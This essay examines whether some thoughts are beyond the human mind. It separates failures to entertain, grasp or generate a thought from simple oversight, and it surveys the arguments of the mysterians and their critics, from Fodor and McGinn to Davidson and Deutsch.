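# Unthinkable thoughts: what a mind cannot think and what it did not think of

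## What it means to say that a mind cannot think something

An unthinkable thought, in the literal sense, is one that some mind cannot have. A dog presumably has no thoughts about prime numbers, and philosophers have long asked whether there are truths about the world that humans cannot think. Psychologists face a more modest version of this question when a person fails to solve a puzzle. People who test AI systems face it too when they want to know whether a failed task shows a missing ability. In each case, the observer sees that a thought did not occur and has to work out why.

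In the candle problem, which the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1935, a person gets a candle, a book of matches and a box of thumbtacks, and has to fix the candle to a wall so that no wax drips onto the table below. Some people try to tack the candle to the wall and others try to glue it on with melted wax, but neither method works. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* (2026), a study of insight in birds, explains that the solver has to see the box as more than a holder for tacks. People who have missed the solution understand it at once when someone tells them, often with some annoyance. This shows that they were able to think of the box as a shelf, even though they had not done so.

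### Four ways of not having a thought

Test scores do not show this difference. *Can Habits Impede Creativity by Inducing Fixation?* showed people a drawing of the candle, the matches and the box on a screen and gave them up to eight minutes to type an answer. An answer earned one point if it got the candle onto the wall and used the box as a platform, and zero otherwise. A zero therefore shows only that someone did not give such an answer in the time allowed. A person who would have seen the answer in the ninth minute gets a zero, and so would a creature with no concept of a shelf. At least four different failures could produce that score.

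In the most radical sense, the reasoner cannot entertain the thought at all. To entertain a thought is to have its content in mind, whether or not one believes it. The standard example is a dog, which cannot think about the properties of electrons. No hint or explanation will enable it to grasp that electrons are negatively charged. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) takes this example from the philosopher Colin McGinn, who calls the condition cognitive closure.

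In his blog essay *Unthinkable thoughts*, Wheatley illustrates how a mind could be unable to entertain a thought. He borrows from the way language models represent meanings, as positions in a space with many dimensions. If the space has too few dimensions, different things get the same position. For example, a map that records only latitude and longitude gives the same position to the road over a bridge and the road beneath it. To a mind with the same defect, there would seem to be only one road, so it would not be confused. The illustration makes the idea of a thought that a mind cannot entertain less mysterious, but it isn't evidence about people, because Wheatley expects human minds to work quite differently from language models.

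A second failure is being able to state a thought without grasping it. Grasping a thought here means finding it intelligible, not just being able to repeat it or calculate with it. Most people who have studied some mathematics have checked every line of a proof, found no mistake, and still had no idea why the theorem is true. Vlerick and Boudry base their paper on the distinction between being unable to produce a true theory of something and being unable to grasp that theory intuitively. They argue that the second inability does not imply the first, so people might one day have the correct theory of some phenomenon and use it without ever feeling that it makes sense.

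There are also thoughts that a reasoner can entertain once given them but cannot generate itself. Suppose a chess program discards every line of play that begins by giving up the queen, before calculating where the line leads. If someone sets up the position that follows a winning queen sacrifice, the program evaluates it correctly and plays on to checkmate. But it can never choose the sacrifice itself, however many games it plays, and anyone can confirm this by reading its code.

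With people there is no code to read, and examples are harder to establish. Wheatley mentions AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which found things in the game that no human had thought of. Professional players could study those moves afterwards and learn from them, so the moves were not beyond human thought in the way that electrons are beyond a dog. But the record of past games doesn't show whether human players were unable to find the moves or just hadn't found them yet.

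The mildest failure is the one in the candle problem, where the solver can entertain and grasp the thought and could have generated it, but on this occasion did not.

The four failures are logically related, but they do not form a single order of severity. A mind that cannot entertain a thought can neither grasp it nor generate it, but a mind can grasp a thought without generating it, or generate one without fully grasping it. For example, people easily grasp the candle solution that they failed to generate. Max Planck generated the idea of packets of energy in 1900 as a formal device to make a formula come out right, years before he or anyone else had much idea what they meant. A mind that cannot entertain or generate a thought also does not generate it on any given day, so the absence of a thought is, by itself, little evidence of which failure occurred.

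### One word for all of them

English has a single word for this whole range. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* the regime designs a language, Newspeak, that is supposed to make rebellious thoughts unthinkable, and there the word means that nobody could so much as entertain them. Wheatley uses it in the same way, for thoughts that a mind is "literally incapable of thinking". But people also call the distance to the Andromeda galaxy unthinkably large, although they can state it (about two and a half million light years) and do arithmetic with it. What they lack is a grasp of it. A historian who writes that general relativity would have been unthinkable without the geometry of the nineteenth century means that no earlier physicist could have come up with it, and would not deny that a bright one could have followed the explanation. After a disaster, newspapers report that the unthinkable has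 happened, and often this means only that nobody had thought of it. (The moral sense of the word, in which betraying a friend is unthinkable, concerns what a person could bring herself to do and is a separate subject.)

The confusion of "did not" with "cannot" also appears in a textbook, where one would expect more care. Lumen Learning's *Pitfalls to Problem Solving* defines functional fixedness, the difficulty in the candle problem, as a state in which "you cannot perceive" an object being used for anything but its designed purpose. In its examples, you need to prop a door open and "don't think to" use your backpack, or you hunt for scissors when your keys would cut the tape. These are oversights, since nobody in the examples is incapable of perceiving a backpack as a doorstop.

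Specialists have more precise terms than "cannot". Jerry Fodor's term for minds that cannot entertain some hypotheses is "epistemically bounded", according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Ineffability and Philosophy*, a book by the philosopher and psychologist André Kukla. Kukla's list of types of ineffability includes unrepresentability and unabducibility. Abduction is the step from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it, so the pair at least resembles the division between thoughts that a mind cannot hold and thoughts that it cannot come up with. These terms have not spread far, and most arguments about the limits of thought still use plain "cannot".

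The unthinkable is also different from the unknowable. Nobody can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, and Vlerick and Boudry point out that an extraterrestrial could not either, however intelligent it was. The obstacle is the observer's place in space and time. People can think of many possibilities for what is out there, such as more galaxies or nothing at all, but they cannot find out which are true. A thought is unthinkable when the obstacle lies in the thinker. Vlerick and Boudry add that the obstacle has to hold in principle, so a question that stays open forever because nobody had the time or money to pursue it does not count.

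### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity to do something, from performance, the behaviour that shows the capacity or fails to show it. A man at a party wants to introduce his neighbour of ten years to a friend, but he cannot recall her name until he is on the way home. His performance failed while his competence was intact. The friend, who saw only the introduction, could not have told whether the man had momentarily forgotten the name or had never known it.

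If he produces the right name even once, he almost certainly knows it, since a lucky guess is unlikely. Failing to produce it is weaker evidence that he doesn't know it, because he may have been tired, flustered or thinking about something else.

This distinction is also open to abuse, because anyone who wants to credit a person, an animal or a machine with an ability can always claim that the competence was there but something interfered with it. Such a claim is worth little until someone identifies the obstacle, removes it, and sees the behaviour change.

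Experiments with apes show that an animal may fail a task under one set of conditions and still be able to think of the solution. In *Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)*, a peanut lay out of reach in a tube, and an ape could float it up by adding water. None of the chimpanzees or gorillas in Leipzig solved the problem. But nine of 24 chimpanzees at a sanctuary added water to the tube, and five of those got the peanut, so at least some chimpanzees can think of using water as a tool. When the experimenters gave the Leipzig chimpanzees a new water dispenser, the difference between the two groups disappeared. The experimenters suggest that functional fixedness might explain the earlier failure, presumably because the Leipzig chimpanzees knew the old dispenser only as a place to drink. Whatever the explanation, the change in behaviour shows that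 the first round had not measured what those chimpanzees could do. The gorillas' failure in that round is therefore not enough to tell whether they were unable to think of the solution or just needed a different dispenser.

### Hamming's analogy

Most of these cases are about thoughts that somebody has had. The more ambitious claim is that there are thoughts no human can have, and the best-known short argument for it comes from the mathematician Richard Hamming. In a 1980 essay on why mathematics works so well in physics, he observed that dogs smell odours and hear sounds that people cannot, and that there are wavelengths people cannot see and flavours they cannot taste. He asked why, given how human brains are built, anyone should be surprised by the remark "Perhaps there are thoughts we cannot think", and suggested that evolution may have blocked some directions of thought. He had been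 using the analogy in conversation for some time. The man who introduced his 1986 talk *You and Your Research* remembered a version ending with "maybe computers have thoughts that people cannot think", from a conference in Dublin about ten years earlier.

Hamming suggested that there may be thoughts our brains cannot think. This possibility is hard to dismiss, because brains are finite and were shaped by evolution. He estimated that at most about twenty generations separate us from Galileo and Newton, far too few for natural selection to have adapted the brain to modern science. However, the evidence he offered shows only that some things are hard to grasp. He noted, correctly, that people think well about things of roughly their own size and have trouble with the very small and the very large, but physicists still think about electrons and galaxies every day.

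The argument also assumes that thinking resembles sensing, so that a mind is limited to a range of thinkable contents as an ear is limited to a band of frequencies. The resemblance is only partial, because thoughts have parts, and a person can combine old parts into a thought that nobody has had before, much as a speaker puts known words together into a new sentence. An ear cannot extend its range in this way. Hamming's own examples show the difference. People with ordinary eyes cannot see ultraviolet light, yet people discovered it, measured it and worked out that bees can see it.

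Someone who likes the analogy can reply that recombining has to start from some set of concepts. If a mind's basic concepts are fixed, there may be contents it cannot assemble from them. Wheatley's picture of a mind with too few dimensions is a version of this reply. Wheatley does not know where the human limit lies. He says it may be too remote for anyone to reach in a lifetime, or close by but overlooked, like the blind spot in each eye.

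Another difference between sensing and thinking matters more for the question of evidence. We know that people cannot hear a dog whistle because, when someone blows it, a microphone registers the sound and the listener reports nothing. The microphone gives independent proof that there was something to hear. For a thought, the proof that there is something to think can come from someone who has the thought. In the case of the dog and the electron, humans have the thought and can watch the dog fail to have it. In the candle problem, the experimenter knows the answer and, even more usefully, can tell it to the solver.

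When someone fails to solve a problem, the quickest way to test whether she cannot think of the solution or merely did not is to tell her what it is. If she understands it, the thought was within her reach all along. If she does not, the test is inconclusive, because she may be incapable of the thought, the explanation may have been bad, or she may need more time. Nobody can run this test on a thought that no human has ever had, so a case that such a thought is out of reach has to rest on other evidence.

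## The view that some truths are closed to human minds

A philosopher who believes that some truths are beyond human thought cannot state one, because stating it would mean thinking it. Those who hold the view therefore argue from the nature of the mind, or from problems that people have tried and failed to solve. The best known of them are Jerry Fodor, Noam Chomsky, Thomas Nagel and Colin McGinn, and their critics often call them the "new mysterians". They do not think the truths in question are magical. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn (2014) writes, "Knowledge is a matter of biological luck, not divine guarantee."

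### Minds with built-in structure

Fodor (1983), in *Modularity of Mind*, argued that human minds are epistemically bounded. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, lays out the argument in four steps:

1. Human minds have built-in structure.
2. Built-in structure limits which beliefs a mind can entertain.
3. A mind with such limits is closed to some truths that matter.
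4. So human minds are closed to some truths that matter.

The claim about structure is hard to dispute. Fodor remarks that unstructured objects, such as bricks, have no beliefs and learn nothing. The claim about limits also has considerable support. A child who hears adults call several animals "dog" could conclude that the word means dog, or furry thing below waist height, or dog until next Friday and cat from then on. What she has heard fits all three. If she took every hypothesis equally seriously, she would never learn the word, so she must start out favoring some hypotheses over others, and nothing guarantees that such preferences suit every truth.

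But a leaning can delay a hypothesis without excluding it. Someone who tries simple explanations before strange ones will get to the strange ones if she lives long enough. Fodor needs limits that exclude some hypotheses, but in the passage Vlerick quotes, he says only that it is "hard to see how" a theory of the mind could avoid such limits. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) quotes a bolder remark, in which he dismisses the idea of an unbounded mind as "just incoherent".

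Fodor had another reason to expect limits that put some thoughts out of reach. He held that every primitive concept, one that cannot be broken down into simpler concepts, is innate, and that people form new concepts only by combining the ones they have. If so, people could never think a thought that required a primitive concept they lacked. But few philosophers accept his premise about innate concepts. Fodor counted the concept of a proton as primitive, which implies that Aristotle was born with it. Even from this premise, Fodor concluded only that there is "no guarantee" that our innate concepts include the ones a true science needs.

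Kukla's *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds possible syntactic, abductive and implementational limits to those that come from missing concepts. The chess program that never evaluates a move that gives up its queen has an abductive limit. So minds could be bounded, as Fodor claims, even if he is wrong about innate concepts.

Vlerick accepts that human minds have limits but rejects the inference that some truths are therefore closed to them. He says this inference confuses a representation with the thing it represents. Two creatures might represent points in space differently. One uses a pair of coordinates, while the other divides space into frames, and each frame into smaller frames, until it has narrowed down the point. Each may be unable to think in the other's way, yet both can pick out the same points with the same precision. Likewise, a bat can locate a fly by echo and a frog can locate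 the same fly by sight. So even if aliens had theories that no human could follow, humans might still have their own theories about the same things.

This shows that the inference fails, since a mind can lack some ways of representing the world without missing any part of it. But human limits may not be harmless in this way. The two creatures have equal reach only because Vlerick designed them that way. If the second could divide its frames only four times, there would be points it could never tell apart. The fact that human minds have structure doesn't settle whether they resemble the unlimited divider or the one that stops at four, which depends on the particular structure they have. Vlerick claims only that the inference fails, and he says that closure may turn out to be real.

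### Chomsky's mysteries

Chomsky reached a conclusion like Fodor's through his work on language. He holds that children can learn grammar from patchy evidence because an inborn language faculty rules out most possible grammars in advance. Languages with those grammars are therefore unlearnable. He supposes that people also have a "science-forming faculty", which likewise lets them form some theories but not others. He calls the questions that this faculty can answer "problems", even if nobody has answered them yet, and those it cannot answer in principle "mysteries". Heredity, for example, was a problem before the discovery of DNA. Chomsky doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between the two, but he regards it as a truism that mysteries exist for creatures with a fixed biology.

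The analogy explains why ability and inability should come together, but it is weaker than it looks, because people who cannot pick up a language in childhood may still be able to work it out later. Suppose explorers find aliens whose grammar no human infant could acquire. Linguists might still decipher it over twenty years, as people decipher dead scripts, and write a grammar book that they consult whenever they want to say something. Vlerick leaves room for this when he says that humans could not acquire such a language "at least not in the way young children acquire a first language". He adds that a limit on grammar restricts how people express things, but not necessarily what they can express. If science is like language, the built-in faculty may determine which theories come easily, and people may reach others by slow, roundabout methods.

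### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Nagel's argument in chapter VI of *The View from Nowhere* (1986) does not depend on a theory of how minds work. He observes that people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like that, and nobody with greater abilities had ever existed, light would still travel as Maxwell's equations describe, but nobody would be able to think that it did.

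Nagel then imagines beings who stand to us as we stand to the nine-year-olds. They could truly say that there are things about the world that humans cannot conceive. In the same world without these beings, this would still be true, though no one would be there to say it. Nagel was arguing against Donald Davidson, who denied that anyone can make sense of a way of thinking that we could not translate into our own.

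This is the most persuasive argument for the possibility of closure, because each step is so ordinary. Everyone agrees that the nine-year-olds miss something, and it would be odd if the truths they miss depended on cleverer people being around to know them. But the argument does not make it likely that we are in the nine-year-olds' position. We could tell the same story about a world in which humans could understand everything, by imagining superior beings and then removing them. The story would be false of that world where it says the superior beings find something humans cannot conceive, but we cannot tell from the story whether humans can understand everything in our own world.

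### McGinn and the problem of consciousness

McGinn is the only one of the four philosophers who has tried in detail to say which truths humans are missing. In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, he calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property, and closed to a theory if they cannot extend to an understanding of it. Closure is usually relative to a kind of mind. Armadillos, for example, cannot solve arithmetic problems that humans can. Closure would be absolute if no possible mind could solve the problem. In either case, a mind's closure to a property does not make the property less real.

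McGinn's best illustration is a mind of the kind the philosopher David Hume mistakenly thought humans have, in which all ideas are copies of sense impressions. Such a mind could have no idea of an atom, so here a built-in limit really does produce closure. The mind could see water boil and iron rust, and it might well feel that these things needed explaining, but it could never form the explanation. If it were moderately intelligent, the physical world would permanently baffle it.

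McGinn thinks humans are in this position with regard to consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, must explain how brain activity gives rise to experience. People cannot discover P by introspection, because it makes them aware of a pain or a colour but not of how the pain depends on the brain. They cannot perceive P either, because the senses show things in space, and he thinks no spatial property could make the link intelligible. The remaining method is inference from what they perceive, which is how people came to know about molecules and other things they cannot see. But McGinn says that inference from physical data introduces only the concepts needed to explain those data, and that brain scientists never need P because they never need consciousness to explain the physical workings of the brain.

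The claim about inference seems hasty, because brain scientists do not have to work from physical data alone. They can ask a person what she is experiencing while they record her brain activity, and then look for a concept that would explain why the two go together. McGinn may be right that they will fail, but he has not ruled out such a concept. His support for the claim about the senses is weaker still. He invites readers to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would "allay the feeling of mystery", and predicts that they won't be able to.

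In *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), McGinn offered a more general explanation. He conjectured that people understand a subject only by finding its basic elements and the laws under which they combine, which he called "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings", or CALM. Physicists explain objects in terms of particles, grammarians explain sentences in terms of words, and geometers explain figures in terms of lines and planes. He thinks conscious states do not arise from parts of the brain in this way, and that free will and the self cannot be explained this way either. If his conjecture is true, no human will understand any of the three.

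Vlerick replies that economics, climate science and epidemiology rely on statistics and do not seem to fit the pattern. Climate science is a poor example, since climate modellers divide the atmosphere into cells and use physical laws to compute what passes between them. Epidemiology is a better example, because doctors had good statistical evidence that smoking causes lung cancer long before anyone could explain in detail how. McGinn could answer that they knew the fact without understanding it. In that case CALM would limit only a special kind of understanding, and people might still discover a great deal about consciousness. McGinn described the conjecture as a "stab" at what a theory of human thought would look like, which is a weak basis for a claim about all future science.

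### Producing a theory without grasping it

Much of McGinn's evidence consists of reports of bewilderment. When he considers how consciousness could come from matter, he writes, "the head spins in theoretical disarray". Vlerick and Boudry reply that bewilderment bears only on grasping a theory, whereas his conclusion is about producing one. They distinguish four situations that people might be in with respect to some property of the world:

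- People can produce the true theory of it and can grasp that theory.
- They can do neither. If someone handed them the true theory, they would be unable to grasp it.
- They cannot produce the true theory, but they have a false one that they grasp very well.
- They can produce the true theory but cannot grasp it.

People can easily understand a false theory. For centuries, educated people had no trouble understanding Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun circles the earth. McGinn knows that this can happen, and thinks that philosophers who claim to have explained consciousness also understand a false theory. Vlerick and Boudry say he overlooks the possibility of a true theory that nobody can understand.

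Boudry and colleagues use quantum mechanics as an example. In the version they discuss, a particle in superposition is in two places at once, and humans may never find this intelligible. Physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to make extremely accurate predictions of how particles behave. Boudry (2017) writes in *Are there “mysteries” that will forever baffle us?* that "we “understand” the quantum world, but we don’t “understand” it." Similarly, Boudry and colleagues point out that mathematicians can count the edges and faces of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, and describe its symmetries, although they probably cannot picture it as they picture a cube.

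Quantum mechanics may not baffle people forever, and Vlerick and Boudry do not insist that it will. People once found it absurd that the earth moves, or that solid objects are mostly empty space. Physicists also disagree about what superposition means, so it may be hard to grasp partly because there is no agreed account of it. The example requires only that people produced the theory before they could make sense of it, and they certainly did.

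McGinn could reply that his conclusion was always about forming concepts, and that the spinning head was only a symptom. His 1989 paper does try to close off every route to the concept of P. But its argument about the senses depends on whether a property would remove the feeling of mystery, which is the confusion Vlerick and Boudry accuse him of. The confusion is plainer where McGinn imagines that God offers us P "on a plate" and asks whether we would still shake our heads. He answers that we would not, which assumes that anyone who had the true theory would find that it made sense. If quantum mechanics is a fair guide, people could be given the correct account of consciousness, confirm it in repeated experiments, and still find it baffling.

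### The assisted mind

People rarely think about difficult subjects with the brain alone. They rely on notation to keep track of numbers, instruments to detect what they cannot sense, and colleagues who know things they do not. A mind with such help is an assisted mind, and Vlerick complains that Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn all measure the unassisted one. McGinn once compared human thinking to human movement, saying that people walk with ease and swim with effort, but that flying "shouldn't even be attempted". This comparison also leaves out assistance, since people fly every day in aeroplanes.

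Some kinds of help let a person pick out a property he cannot naturally detect. Vlerick borrows the case of a colour-blind man whose wife tells him which things are red. He never experiences red, but he can sort red things from the rest. An instrument can also let people detect a property before anyone understands it. Chemists used litmus and similar dyes to identify acids long before they had a good theory of what an acid is.

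Other people extend a mind even further. Boudry and colleagues note that no single physicist understands every detail of the work behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but that the physicists understand it together. People can also combine aids, and new ones keep appearing, so nobody can list in advance what people might understand with them. Boudry and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof lies with the mysterians, who should have to show, for each supposed mystery, that no possible combination of aids would bring people any closer to a solution.

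McGinn might reply that aids add speed and memory, whereas explaining consciousness requires a new kind of idea. Vlerick answers with an example from the history of physics. He says Kant believed that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute. If Kant had been right, no one could have thought of relativity. Einstein did, with the help of mathematics and of measurements that no one could have made with the senses alone. So aids sometimes change which ideas people can have, as well as how fast they can work through them.

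However, help is useful only to a mind that can use it, and this makes Nagel's example hard to answer. His nine-year-olds live among textbooks, computers and patient teachers who already know Maxwell's equations, yet they still cannot understand them. A defender of closure can accept everything Vlerick says about telescopes and aeroplanes and still suspect that some harder truths could be beyond humans in the same way, even with help.

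It is also unclear who has the thought when the understanding is spread over thousands of people. A research community could have a complete, well-tested theory that no member could hold in mind as a whole. Boudry and colleagues call this collective understanding. It may be all that anyone needs to predict eclipses or design drugs. But it would disappoint a person who hoped to know how her brain produces her experiences, because no specialist could explain the whole answer to her.

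Nobody could meet the burden of proof that Boudry and colleagues set, because nobody can survey every possible combination of aids. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims that a particular question is closed forever, but it is not evidence that all questions are open. An optimist who claimed that they are would have to show that, for every truth, some combination of aids would work.

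Boudry and colleagues also doubt that people would experience a limit, if there is one, as a sudden stop. Science might just slow down, with each advance harder to make than the one before. In that case people would never discover that a truth was closed to them, because it would seem like any other problem that was taking a long time.

### Understanding a question but not its answer

All these writers compare humans with animals. Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel object that the comparison fails at an important point, because animals that cannot understand the answer to a question cannot understand the question either. *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (Bevandić 2017) explains Kriegel's version with the example of rats, which have no grasp of trigonometry but are not puzzled by it. Humans are puzzled by consciousness, and Kriegel thinks they could not be if the solution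 were beyond their concepts. Someone who understands the question "What is John's weight?" need not know that he weighs 150 pounds, but she must see that "150 pounds" would be an answer and that "yes" would not. The possible answers to a question define it, so a person who could not understand any possible solution to the problem of consciousness would not fully understand the problem.

Dennett makes the point with an imaginary library that contains every possible book. One of the books must contain the best statement of the solution to the problem of free will that can be written in English in under five hundred pages of short sentences. If people can understand any English sentence, he asks, couldn't they understand the right sentences in the right order?

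There must be a best English statement of the solution, but it may not be a good one, just as the best drawing of a symphony may not be a good representation of it. If the solution needs a concept that no combination of English words expresses, even the best book in the library will fall short of it. If the book does contain the solution, a reader could still follow every sentence without grasping the whole, as students do with proofs.

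Kriegel's argument is more careful, but it depends on how much a person must know about the answers to understand a question. Erhan Demircioglu, in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, replies that neither this argument nor Kriegel's objection to the comparison with animals is convincing. One counterexample that Bevandić reports is a child who asks where something is. She understands her question, although some possible answers would involve the theory of relativity. Someone who could count only to ten could still ask what John weighs. Kriegel could say that these people have a rough idea of what would count as an answer. But McGinn has a rough idea too, since he expects an ordinary scientific explanation of how consciousness depends on the brain, much like the explanation of how bile depends on the liver. If a rough idea is enough to understand a question, McGinn understands his,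 even though the detailed answer may be beyond him.

Demircioglu also defends the comparison with animals directly. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (2016) distinguishes closure that depends on being unable to understand questions from closure that has nothing to do with language. A colour-blind animal is closed to redness because it cannot see the colour, and a keen nose opens an animal to smells that others miss. Neither case depends on the ability to ask or understand questions. If animals can be closed to properties for reasons unrelated to language, then having language does not guarantee that humans are free of that kind of closure.

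This works as a reply to Dennett and Kriegel, who had explained all animal closure by the lack of language. But colour-blindness limits perception, and the colour-blind man with a helpful wife shows that people can get round such limits. The reply establishes only that unassisted humans might be closed to something they can ask about. Extending this to assisted humans would require a case where, unlike with colour, instruments and other people could not help.

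Demircioglu grants that humans can ask about any property, because asking about a property requires only some description of it. A person who asks "What is that property that theoretical physicists call 'space–time'?" has asked about space-time, even if she knows no physics. This concession helps his case more than it hurts it, because if asking requires so little, being able to ask a question hardly guarantees being able to understand the answer. McGinn, in *Interrogative Closure*, goes further and suggests that there may be questions humans are not equipped to ask at all. Dennett and Kriegel's objection does not apply to such questions, since it begins with a question that somebody has understood.

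### A possibility without an example

Most of the critics accept that some truths could be closed to human minds. Vlerick says so, and he and Boudry add that they have not shown that the human mind is open to everything. Even Kriegel, in remarks that Demircioglu quotes, allows that an evolved mind may be unable in principle to know some things.

It is hard to find an example of a truth that is closed to human minds. Consciousness is the example that defenders have worked out most fully, but Demircioglu, who defends the possibility of closure, does not accept it. Işıkgil (2017), in *An Analysis on McGinn’s Mysterianism*, reports Demircioglu's argument that McGinn's reasons for thinking the solution to the problem of consciousness is closed to us contradict his claim that a natural solution exists. Işıkgil disputes this, but even if she is right, it would show only that McGinn's position is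 consistent.

McGinn has become more confident. In 1989 he called the long failure to explain consciousness "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". In a later essay, *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he calls closure "a biological law" and finds it in consciousness, the origin of the universe, the nature of numbers, and the analysis of knowledge, goodness and beauty. So far, nobody has explained any of these to his satisfaction. But heredity was also unexplained in 1850, and biologists have since explained it.

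## The view that no thought is beyond us in principle

Some writers doubt that any truth could be beyond the human mind. Ludwig Wittgenstein and Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could make sense of such a limit. The physicist David Deutsch and the novelist Greg Egan think the human mind is too general to have such a limit. The philosopher Thomas Hofweber thinks the sentence "we can express every fact" may be true simply because of how the word "every" works.

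### Drawing a limit from the inside

In the preface to the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Wittgenstein says that his book will draw a limit to the expression of thoughts, not to thought itself. To draw a limit to thought, he says, we would have to be able to think what lies on both sides of it, and so "think what cannot be thought". He therefore draws his limit in language, and says that what lies beyond it is simply nonsense.

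Wittgenstein's remark is about thought as such, whereas Fodor and McGinn make a claim about one kind of mind. Humans can draw a limit to what dogs can think, and a cleverer being could do the same for humans. Wittgenstein gives a good reason why people cannot draw their own limit, but they may still have one.

People can also talk about a thought without having it, just as someone who knows no physics can ask about space-time. *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (Hofweber 2016) makes a similar point about facts, calling a fact ineffable if people can neither say nor think it. An object about which nobody can say anything true would be paradoxical, because that description already says something true about it. An ineffable fact avoids this paradox because people can say many true things about it, including that they cannot state it. So the sentence "there are truths that no human can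 think" makes sense, even though no human could give an example.

### Languages that nobody could translate

Davidson approached the question through language. Suppose explorers land on a planet whose inhabitants make complicated noises at one another, and linguists work for decades without translating any of the noises. The explorers might conclude that the inhabitants have thoughts no human can have, or that the noises are not speech.

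Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, considers a very short argument for the second conclusion: any evidence that we could not interpret an activity in our language would also be evidence that the activity was not speech. He finds this unsatisfactory because it comes close to stipulating that a language is whatever we can translate. He thinks the conclusion is true, but he wants to argue for it rather than stipulate it.

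Davidson starts from how we interpret other people. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each.) Either he has mistaken the boat, or he uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If he has good eyes and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. We can choose between them only because we assume that he believes roughly what we would believe in his place. With a complete stranger, whose words and beliefs are both unknown to us, Davidson says we cannot even begin without assuming general agreement. Anyone we can interpret will therefore agree with us about most things.

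Davidson rejects the objection that an untranslatable language could still be full of true sentences, because he thinks we do not understand truth independently of translation. For example, we can translate the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss", so we know that it is true if and only if snow is white. Without a translation, we would have nothing to put after "if and only if".

Davidson also considers a chain of translators in which English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If the Saturnian told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood him correctly.

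This reply seems too quick. Suppose the Saturnian speaks fluent English, has worked at a seismological institute for thirty years, and passes on Plutonian earthquake forecasts that are accurate to the minute. She can explain part of the Plutonians' method but says the rest cannot be put into English. We could doubt her, but we believe human experts on much weaker evidence. Hofweber proposes a similar case as a test of whether a truth is beyond us in principle. In it, a creature knows the truth and has mastered our language but cannot communicate the truth to us, however hard it tries.

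Hofweber thinks such a creature could easily help us refer to objects that we had no way of referring to. It could tell us its names for them, much as other people enable us to refer to Socrates. But it might be unable to help if we lacked a whole form of thought. When we say that the bridge fell because the bolts rusted, the word "because" joins two complete sentences, which is a different structure from ascribing a property to a thing. There may be other structures that no human language has. Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, argues that we should not express the idea of a human limit as a claim that there could be ineffable facts or truths. But however philosophers describe such a limit, the Saturnian's forecasts would give us reason to suspect that we have one.

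Nagel's objection to Davidson is more general. He says that Davidson makes what exists depend on what people could recognise. Nagel imagines people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. If a philosopher among them argued that no truths were beyond their understanding because they could never identify one that was, he would be wrong.

Davidson's conclusion is more cautious than the view that humans can think everything. He says that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts "radically different from our own". He adds that it would be equally wrong to announce that all speakers share one scheme, because if we cannot intelligibly say that schemes differ, we cannot intelligibly say that they are the same. He would not accept that this leaves a hidden fact about whether such schemes exist. But to get from "nobody could recognise it" to "there is no such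 thing", one has to assume that anything that exists could be recognised, which Nagel denies.

Davidson's argument is also strongest against minds wholly alien to ours, and McGinn's view does not require such minds. Davidson accepts that we can make sense of a local failure of translation, because the sentences we can translate help us locate it. Visitors could discuss arithmetic, lunch and the weather with us and become unintelligible to us only when they explained consciousness.

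Davidson also says in passing that he will ignore cases where translation works in only one direction, which are the cases that believers in closure have in mind. For example, an adult can put everything a two-year-old says into adult English, but the two-year-old cannot put a lease into her own words. Hernández Iglesias, in *Esquemas y rudimentos*, argues that Davidson's principle of translatability, on which no two languages can be mutually untranslatable, does not fit with explanations of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. He objects that the principle conflicts with the rest of Davidson's programme, without defending the idea that different peoples live in different conceptual worlds.

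### Universal computers and universal understanding

If humans can think every truth, then the truths we can think match the truths there are exactly, and Hofweber says this match would need explaining. It would be remarkable luck if minds that evolved among middle-sized objects were suited to everything else as well. Hofweber concludes that without an explanation, we should expect that there is no such match.

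Deutsch and Egan explain this view by comparing minds to computers. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and proved that one such machine, with the right instructions, can do the work of any other. Apart from their limited memory, ordinary computers are universal in the same sense. Egan said in an interview that his Amiga from 1988 could do anything his iMac from 2008 could do, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that minds are similar. Other beings might think faster than we do or know more facts, but they would use the same basic tools.

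Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), calls people "universal explainers", meaning they can explain anything that any being can. He argues that if aliens understand more than we do because they have more speed or memory, we can make up the difference with computers. He regards the claim that aliens have a superior kind of understanding, one that no amount of speed and memory could provide, as an appeal to the supernatural.

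Thinking differs from sensing in being universal, which weakens Hamming's analogy between them. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation by hand, whereas no ear can imitate every other ear. If an alien's brain does nothing that a computer could not do, then a person could work through every step it takes when it understands consciousness.

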